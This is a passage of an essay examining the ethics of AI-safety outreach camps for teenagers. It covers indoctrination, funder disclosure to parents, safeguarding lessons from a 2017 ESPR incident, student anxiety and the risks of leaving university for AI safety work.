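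The third view concerns how students hold their beliefs afterward. Siegel (2009) argues in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* that the mark of indoctrination is believing something regardless of the evidence. Siegel is replying to Callan and Arena, who emphasize closed-mindedness caused by emotional attachment, where a belief is so much a part of someone's identity that contrary evidence feels like a threat. On both accounts, indoctrination comes in degrees and people can recover from it.

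Siegel also separates being open-minded from reasoning well. A 16-year-old may listen sincerely to every objection and still have no idea whether a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate. So a camp can't show that it has treated students fairly just by pointing out how freely they argue.

A program could test for the third kind of indoctrination. A year after the camp, it could ask students what evidence would make them more or less worried about AI, and have both a believer and a skeptic grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The test should include students who rejected the argument, because they may have been just as careless as those who accepted it.

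A camp can be fair to students without debating everything. Ranalli observes that treating flat-earth theories as a serious option would mislead students about the state of the evidence. Similarly, a camp doesn't need to find someone to deny that AI is improving quickly. But informed people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether preventing one should come before other problems.

### Freedom of thought and parents' guidance

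The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) binds governments, not camps, and the United States has never ratified it. It is still a useful statement of what children and parents can reasonably expect. An argument from it would go:

1. Children have a right to freedom of thought, and to seek and receive ideas of all kinds (Articles 13 and 14).
2. Parents have a right and a duty to guide a child's use of freedom of thought, in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities" (Article 14).
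3. Parents can't give guidance about an attempt to persuade their child if they don't know about it.
4. So a program that hopes to change what a minor thinks is important should tell the parents.

The third step is hard to deny, though it isn't in the Convention. The first step protects the student against the parents too, because it counts against keeping a curious teenager away from arguments about AI. The reference to evolving capacities means parents should have much more influence over a 13-year-old, the youngest age Atlas accepted in 2023, than over someone who turns 18 in a month.

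Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. The funder's reasoning about talent mostly concerns what students could do for the world. A career in AI safety may also be good for the student, but a recruiter who thinks the world is at stake has a strong reason not to examine closely whether it is.

### Why steering worries people

A former ESPR student, who first went at 17 and loved it, still found outreach to school students more ethically questionable than outreach to undergraduates. The student wrote that teenagers seemed more impressionable, especially around people they respect, but admitted that undergraduates are impressionable too and that any line would be somewhat arbitrary.

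Someone replied that teenagers will absorb some set of values anyway, so people in EA might as well share theirs carefully. One answer was that EA's values are "more totalizing" than most alternatives, meaning they are meant to govern more of a person's life. Another was that most teenagers never encounter influence this strong and deliberate of any kind. The second answer seems better, because many moral and religious views are also demanding, but few students spend eleven days with a dozen brilliant adults who share one.

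Deference is also harder to avoid with AI than with many subjects, because much of the best evidence about current systems belongs to the companies that build them. Even METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic. Professionals therefore have to decide whom to trust. A 16-year-old can reasonably do the same, but at a camp the organizers have chosen the people the student meets.

### Why some steering may be right

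Sonia Maria Pavel argues in *The Limits of "Indoctrination" Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that every teacher steers students. A teacher in Idaho got into trouble for a classroom sign reading "Everyone is welcome here", but bare walls would have influenced the children too. A first course in political philosophy changed the direction of Pavel's life, in ways that Pavel doesn't think a student could have examined at the time. Pavel concludes that looking for a neutral line between education and indoctrination is a mistake, and that people should argue openly about what is worth teaching.

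This is a good reply to anyone who says that camps should be neutral. It doesn't excuse a program that doesn't disclose its purpose, because people can't argue openly about an aim they haven't heard of. Some kinds of steering are also worse than others. A teacher influences the class by assigning Marx, but giving Marxists better grades is worse.

AI will also shape these students' working lives, and perhaps much else, more than those of the adults deciding what to tell them. Staying silent has consequences, because a student who first hears a serious argument about AI at 21 may already have chosen a different degree than they would have if they had heard it sooner. They would have been better off hearing the argument earlier if it is sound, or hearing it from someone who also explained what was wrong with it if it is not.

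This supports telling teenagers about AI risk and arguing with them about it. It gives much less support to paying them to agree or asking them for promises, since students can hear and debate the whole argument without either.

### What people say about hearing it young

In the foundation's 2020 survey, few respondents wished they had heard about these ideas later. Someone in EA also asked acquaintances about finding the movement at school, and the three who described its effect on their lives were all glad they had found it. One had come across the ideas at 13, through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and thought life would have been a lot worse without them. Another had been short of friends for years and now had many, almost all in EA. The third left home at 17, moved near people from EA and the rationality community, and felt better immediately.

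Most of the people in that conversation had found the ideas on their own, in blogs, books or podcasts, so their happiness is weak evidence of what happens when an adult sets out to persuade a teenager. They disagreed about recruitment. One argued that morally serious teenagers will find a cause anyway, such as climate activism or socialism, so EA should be among the choices. A professor, who in eighth or ninth grade had read a philosopher's case for helping distant strangers, worried that the pressure to do the *most* good could make young people quite unhappy while they were still working out who they were.

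The most critical account is by a young person who came across EA while struggling to imagine life after school. Joining seemed like "a no-brainer", and EA quickly became part of the writer's identity, which is the condition Callan and Arena worry about. The writer wished people had described their worldview more and prescribed it less, and found discussions of AI safety harder in this respect than EA in general. The writer also disliked the mystique around some well-known figures.

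Whether people recruited as students are later glad or regretful is weak evidence about whether it was right to recruit them. People who have fully adopted a set of values will judge their recruitment by those values, so a successfully indoctrinated student would be glad too. People who leave may blame their recruiters for choices they made freely. The details in their accounts, such as having almost all of one's friends in the movement, are more informative than whether the writer is pleased.

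### Churches, armies and companies

Church youth groups also hope to shape what teenagers live for. But parents usually know what the church believes, and many send their children because they share its beliefs. Feinberg thought parents should try to pass on their values, and a camp instructor can't claim the same role. In the camps' favor, a student can compare forecasts about AI with what happens over the next few years, which is rarely possible with a church's central beliefs.

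Military recruiters in schools offer money, training and status to minors and people who are barely adults. They also ask for a binding commitment that could get the recruit killed, and no AI safety program asks for anything close to that. But military recruiters wear uniforms, so every student knows who they are and what they want. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child has an optional protocol on children in armed conflict, which requires countries that accept volunteers under 18 to get their parents' informed consent and explain the duties involved. An AI safety camp could meet both requirements with one letter that honestly describes the camp.

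Company-sponsored science camps are the closest comparison, since trading firms already help pay for SPARC. A sponsor may want goodwill and future employees, but a student can enjoy an oil company's robotics camp without forming any opinion about oil. A foundation that funds a camp in the hope that students will care about AI risk wants to influence their values, though it doesn't profit if they do. SPARC now brings several of these interests together. According to its appeal on Manifund, its staff include employees of Hudson River Trading, MATS and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

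### How the programs do on these tests

In its 2022 announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, Atlas named its two main funders and promised help "especially, but not exclusively" to students whose goals would improve the world. The announcement did not mention that Open Philanthropy, one of those funders, classified its grant as funding to grow the community that works on global catastrophic risks.

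FABRIC is inconsistent about naming its camps' funders. ESPR names Carina Initiatives. PAIR's *FAQs* include the same question about who runs the camp and how it is funded, but the answer describes FABRIC and names no funder. Both camps' notes for parents cover travel, airport pickups and first aid, which are probably what most parents ask about first. A sentence about the camp's purpose would fit easily in the same notes.

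Opposing views get less attention than they should. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should hear opinions from those who believe them, because a teacher's summary is rarely as convincing. ESPR's staff page has listed a researcher on value learning and an instructor who helps run a program on making AI beneficial, while SPARC's AI safety classes have teachers from MATS and BlueDot. None of them is an obvious choice to argue that the danger is exaggerated, or that a gifted student should work on malaria instead. SPARC already hosts guest talks, so it could invite a speaker who holds either view.

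The Apollo Fellowship was a 2022 summer camp for high school and first-year college debaters. Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Fellowship* records about $322,000 in funding from Open Philanthropy and describes the camp's focus as concepts related to effective altruism. The camp had an advantage on the question of steering, because competitive debaters are used to defending whichever side they draw. Arguing a side for points is good practice in taking it seriously, though it isn't the same as meeting someone who holds that view.

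The Atlas scholarship didn't depend on what fellows believed after winning it. Once they turned 18, they could request money each year for stated purposes or take a lump sum, and the permitted uses included tuition, travel and unpaid internships. A fellow who dismissed AI risk could still have spent the $50,000 on training as a dentist. Any pressure to agree came earlier, when applicants were guessing what the judges wanted to hear. Asking them to argue *against* an essay on AI risk was a sensible way to reduce that pressure. Non-Trivial handled this less well under its old prize criteria, which seem to have favored some causes, but it has since changed them.

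Students can leave these programs without repaying anything, and at ESPR they can skip any class. But leaving gets socially harder with time, because someone whose friends are nearly all in EA may lose many of them by changing their mind. One person who found EA at school thought it was good to join the community early, but almost always bad to have no other. Camps can help by offering alumni the same support whatever they go on to do. SPARC does some of this by helping alumni run mathematics competitions.

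Outside checks on these programs are weak. In *Running an EA outreach project involving high school* (2021), the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked organizers of school programs to contact it, because work with teenagers carries risks that are rarer with adults. Contacting the team was voluntary, and a later note said it might have limited capacity to advise.

### Camps about reasoning and programs about AI safety

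A program that names AI safety as its goal hides little from students or parents. Students apply because they are interested, and parents can look the subject up. The main risk is that the program will be one-sided, which the organizers can make less likely by assigning better readings and including a few critics.

Most of what students learn at a camp that teaches reasoning broadly will be useful whether or not they ever worry about AI, and they meet instructors with many different interests. A funder's hopes may have little effect on what happens in class. But these camps can have the most to disclose, even though they push students least. Families who apply for statistics and game theory haven't agreed to an attempt to interest their child in AI risk, and they can't judge how mild the attempt is if nobody tells them about it.

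FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* lists "Why do you believe what you believe, and when did it start?" among the themes that students commonly appreciate. Students can only answer that question properly about AI if they know who wanted them to hear the arguments. SPARC could tell families that its staff teach some AI safety, that past funders hoped this would lead students to work on the problem, and that students are free to ignore it. The camp might lose a few applicants whose parents object, but those parents would presumably also have objected if they had found out later.

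## What care do residential programs owe to teenagers?

Parents who send a teenager to a camp trust the organizers with the child's safety and with what the child will hear about AI. At ESPR in 2017, many staff members already had doubts about a helper on their team.

### What went wrong at ESPR

In September 2018, three public posts accused someone who had helped at the ESPR camp of serious abuse. CFAR, the nonprofit that had helped run the camp, considered the accusations credible and published a detailed account of its mistakes in 2019.

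CFAR wrote that it knew of no allegations when it accepted the person's help. But many of its staff had found the person sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms, and CFAR called it "an obvious error" to have ignored this when staffing a youth program. Nobody had looked up the person's old writing online. Doing so might have revealed that several other communities had expelled them.

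During the camp, the person invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and go with them to a festival. The person had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in to prevent the trip, though the student had already decided not to go. The student doesn't believe the invitation caused any harm, and CFAR doesn't believe the person harmed any student, but CFAR still called the invitation "a clear violation of common sense ethics". If there had been a written rule against inviting students on private trips, the employee would have had no reason to ask the director for permission.

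CFAR kept the person out of later youth programs but still let them attend its events for adults, a decision it came to regret. In January 2018 a complaint about the person reached CFAR's disputes panel of three unpaid volunteers, one of whom worked for CFAR. In April the panel recommended against a ban. CFAR's leaders accepted the panel's report, which did not mention that the complaint alleged abuse. They later admitted that they should have noticed how closely the report followed the person's own story, and that they had not made sure the panel learned how to investigate such a complaint.

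When the posts appeared, the panel sent a number of people an email that named the complainant. CFAR apologized, disbanded the panel and banned the accused person until a better process could review the case. About a year after the camp, it also told ESPR's students and their parents about the allegations. The employee who had asked for permission left in November 2018, and CFAR ruled out any future staff or volunteer role for them.

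CFAR promised to be more cautious about whom it invited and adopted policies that made it easier for staff to veto an invitation or record a concern. It also named someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism who would take feedback from people who didn't want to contact CFAR directly. CFAR was unusually frank in its account, admitting that it had spent little time vetting volunteers and guests. But it didn't describe the new policies in enough detail for a parent to judge them, and the outside contact worked for an organization in the same small network. New managers also took over ESPR in 2019. A commenter on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* considered the case a strong reason not to have more programs of this kind without a high degree of assurance that the organizers had learned from it.

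### What official guidance asks for

Much of what would have helped in 2017 is standard advice for anyone who works with children. In England, the Department for Education's *Out-of-school settings* (2020, last updated February 2026) covers activities such as holiday clubs and private tuition. Organizers don't have to follow this non-statutory guidance, but they must obey the laws it describes. In its checklist, the department asks organizers to write a child protection policy, put one person in charge of safeguarding, train staff, and check the identity and criminal record of employees and volunteers. It also wants them to share their policies with parents and let parents ask questions, without which a signature on a consent form doesn't mean much.

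A criminal record check is the easiest of these steps to verify, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the 2017 mistake. CFAR's account mentions no conviction, and the warning signs it describes came from the staff's impressions and the person's public writing. The American Camp Association's *Child Protection is a Shared Responsibility* tells parents to look for camps that also interview applicants in person, check their work history and ask for references from non-relatives. References are especially useful for an international camp like ESPR, since a British check may miss offenses in another country. They also matter in a community where staff often recruit their friends, because friends are more likely to excuse bad behavior.

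The camps easily meet the usual advice on staff numbers. *Adult to child ratios for working with children* (2025), from the British children's charity NSPCC, recommends at least one adult for every ten people aged 13 to 18, and never fewer than two adults, so a camp of 30 students would need three. ESPR has about a dozen staff for 30 students, four times the minimum, but its problem in 2017 wasn't a shortage of adults.

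Rules on private contact are more relevant, and harder for these camps to follow. *Group Management and Supervision of young people Good Practice Guide* (2021), from England's National Youth Agency (NYA), recommends having two adults present with any group of young people. SPARC teaches in seminars of six to eight, so if all 30 students are in class at once, it would need eight to ten adults for four or five seminars. Long conversations with instructors are also one of the camps' main attractions. The NYA accepts one-to-one mentoring if the adult meets the student where other people are around and checks in and out with a manager, so an instructor could talk about mathematics with a student in the dining hall.

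Programs also need rules for guests. SPARC's home page promises students chances to meet its speakers "on a person-to-person level", and many of the speakers will be strangers to most of the staff. The fuller version of the English guidance, from the Department for Education (2025), covers both visiting speakers and overnight stays. The U.S. Center for SafeSport, which handles abuse complaints in American Olympic sports, suggests that parents ask an overnight camp where campers and staff will sleep. Parents of a 16-year-old might reasonably also want to know who will share their child's room. At ESPR, about 40 people share a mansion with around 20 bedrooms, and the students are aged 16 to 19. At PAIR, FABRIC's other camp, students can be as old as 21.

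Both camps keep in touch with their alumni, and SPARC told donors on Manifund that it would fund students' projects after the camp as well as during it. The limits on private contact should therefore last until the student turns 18. The camp could talk with alumni under 18 in group chats that include at least two staff members, and tell parents before inviting a minor to any event.

In the United States, the rules depend partly on the state and on who owns the site. Maryland's health department requires camps to have written procedures for supervising children and reporting abuse, according to the University of Maryland. George Mason University's *University Sponsored Program Guidelines* requires the university's employees to pass a background screening every year before they work with minors, and Virginia law requires them to report suspected abuse. SPARC's 2026 camp was at California State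 University's East Bay campus. The university's San Bernardino campus applies its youth protection guidelines to outside groups that use its buildings. If East Bay does the same, SPARC has to meet the university's standards for protecting minors.

A university site can also give students and staff someone independent to complain to. The University of Southern California's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires people to report inappropriate behavior toward a minor to a university youth protection office. For residential camps in Britain, the safeguarding charity Thirtyone:eight advises reporting every allegation of child abuse to the safeguarding lead, who may have to contact children's services or the police before speaking to parents. The accused leader should step down and return only if the police confirm there is no case to answer. CFAR's panel was handling a complaint from an adult,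 so this procedure didn't strictly apply. But if a camp relied on a similar panel for a student's complaint, three volunteers would be doing work that belongs to the police.

The table compares this guidance with what ESPR tells families in its 2026 FAQ.

| Subject | What the guidance recommends | What ESPR's FAQ covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Criminal record checks, interviews and references | Training for some staff in first aid and crisis intervention, but not checks |
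| Numbers | At least three adults for 30 teenagers | About 12 staff for 30 students |
| Private contact | Two adults with a group, and one-to-one meetings near other people | Not covered |
| Complaints | A named safeguarding lead who can go to the authorities | An invitation to contact the organizers, but no named lead |
| Travel and health | Emergency contacts and a first-aider | Staff meet all minors at the airport |

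Once ESPR has accepted a student, it may send the family much more about safeguarding than its FAQ contains. SPARC's home page doesn't cover safeguarding, but few camps would put it there. Publishing the whole policy would still be better, since parents could read it before their child applied. Over The Wall, a British charity that runs camps for seriously ill children, does this. Its current *Safeguarding Children Policy* (Johnson, 2026) includes a designated safeguarding officer and a section on whistleblowing. The previous year's edition (McCluskie, 2025) also listed an independent safeguarding adviser. A camp with a $100,000 budget could pay an independent adviser for a few days a year.

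### Students who go home frightened

Even if a camp follows all of this guidance, a student could still go home unable to sleep. Some of the people who know these programs best have worried about this. *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, an essay by CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon, describes people who became disoriented by thinking about AI risk. Shlegeris pointed to the essay and suspected that younger people might be more vulnerable.

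Someone who comes to believe that AI may transform or destroy the world within ten years may wonder why they should study for an exam or save money. This doubt may unsettle a 16-year-old, whose life is mostly preparation for later, more than an adult whose job and family provide routines. Shlegeris also feared that contact with the rationality community could make students less willing to put up with dull coursework, and so hurt their grades and college applications. Shlegeris was much less worried that effective altruism would have this effect.

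Salamon's and Shlegeris's observations are anecdotes, though both had met many newcomers to the field. They are good reason to watch for the problem, but they don't show how common it is. ESPR's 2017 satisfaction survey doesn't show this either, because a student who loved the camp could still have panic attacks months later.

One camp is also too small to show that serious distress is rare. If none of 30 students became seriously distressed, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. After ten summers of that size without a case, it could still be as high as about 1 percent. Camps could learn more by pooling their results and using a standard anxiety questionnaire before the camp, just after it and six months later. They would also need to give it to narrowly rejected applicants for comparison, since teenagers also hear about AI from the news and get anxious before exams.

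Some worry is a sensible response if the danger is real, so a camp shouldn't aim to prevent all fear. A student who is worried but sleeping and doing their homework probably doesn't need help. A camp could teach the most alarming material in the first few days, so that staff can see how students react before they go home. ESPR's crisis-intervention training could be useful here. The Summer Science Program, an American program for high school students, gives its faculty round-the-clock access to a nurse, according to its *For Parents & Families*. A camp could make a similar arrangement with a counselor.

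Students may struggle more after the camp, when they return to friends and parents who have never discussed the risks of AI. Other alumni can comfort them, but a group chat full of equally frightened people could make the fear worse. Staff could call each student two weeks later, which would take ten hours for 30 students at 20 minutes each. The caller should have no stake in whether the student goes into AI safety.

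### Leaving university to work on AI safety

A student who thinks time is short may also question whether to finish a degree. Kairos has seen more of its participants drop out of university to work on AI safety, and calls this "highly risky". It hasn't published how many dropped out or how they are doing now. These participants were in programs for undergraduates and older people, so most were presumably adults, not camp students.

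Whether this counts as a success depends on how much two years are worth. If work loses 10 percent of its value for each year of delay, as assumed before, and stops mattering in ten years, a student with two years of a degree left will contribute 41 percent more by starting now than by finishing first. The gain is 57 percent if the work stops mattering in seven years, and 23 percent if it never does. Finishing the degree is better for the field only if it makes each later year of work more valuable by at least that much. Two more years of lectures may not do that for someone who already has a good job offer.

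Taking these jobs doesn't necessarily mean accepting lower pay either. Kairos advertises generalist (non-research) roles at a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, and more in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adults who understand the risks are also entitled to take them, and some can return to university if the job goes badly.

But the calculation covers only the student's value to the field, and it assumes the student finds useful work, which many won't. Even SPAR, which offers part-time training rather than a job, has roughly 12 applicants for each place. Jobs in the field can also be less secure than they look. Kairos's own grant, for example, covers only two years. If AI progress slows or funders lose interest, a student who left early may have to look for other work without a degree, and neither Kairos nor Coefficient Giving will bear the consequences.

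Dropping out also makes it harder for students to change their minds about AI safety, because someone whose only work experience is in the field has a lot to lose by deciding that the arguments are weaker than they seemed. Undergraduates who drop out soon after a retreat may have had little time to test those arguments.

Kairos's count of former participants in full-time jobs doesn't show whether leaving university was wise, because it leaves out dropouts who end up unemployed. Two years after students leave, Kairos could ask everyone it knows to have left, including those who have stopped answering its emails, whether they would advise a friend to do the same. Until it has those answers, it should treat a student's decision to leave as a risk it helped create, and count the decision as a success only if the student is doing useful work and is glad to have left.

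Program staff could reduce the risk by asking students who are thinking of leaving university whether they have a written offer and whether the university will hold their place. A student with both is taking a much smaller risk than one who leaves to apply for fellowships. A semester off, like Rachel Weinberg's, also lets a student try the work without giving up the degree. Students should also talk to someone outside the field, such as a professor or a relative, before giving up their place.

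The arguments for leaving university don't apply well to high school. A 16-year-old is much less likely than an undergraduate to have a serious job offer, and may find it hard to go to university later without a high school diploma. If a student at a camp asks an instructor about leaving school to work on AI, the instructor should encourage them to finish and to talk to their parents, and shouldn't offer them a job.
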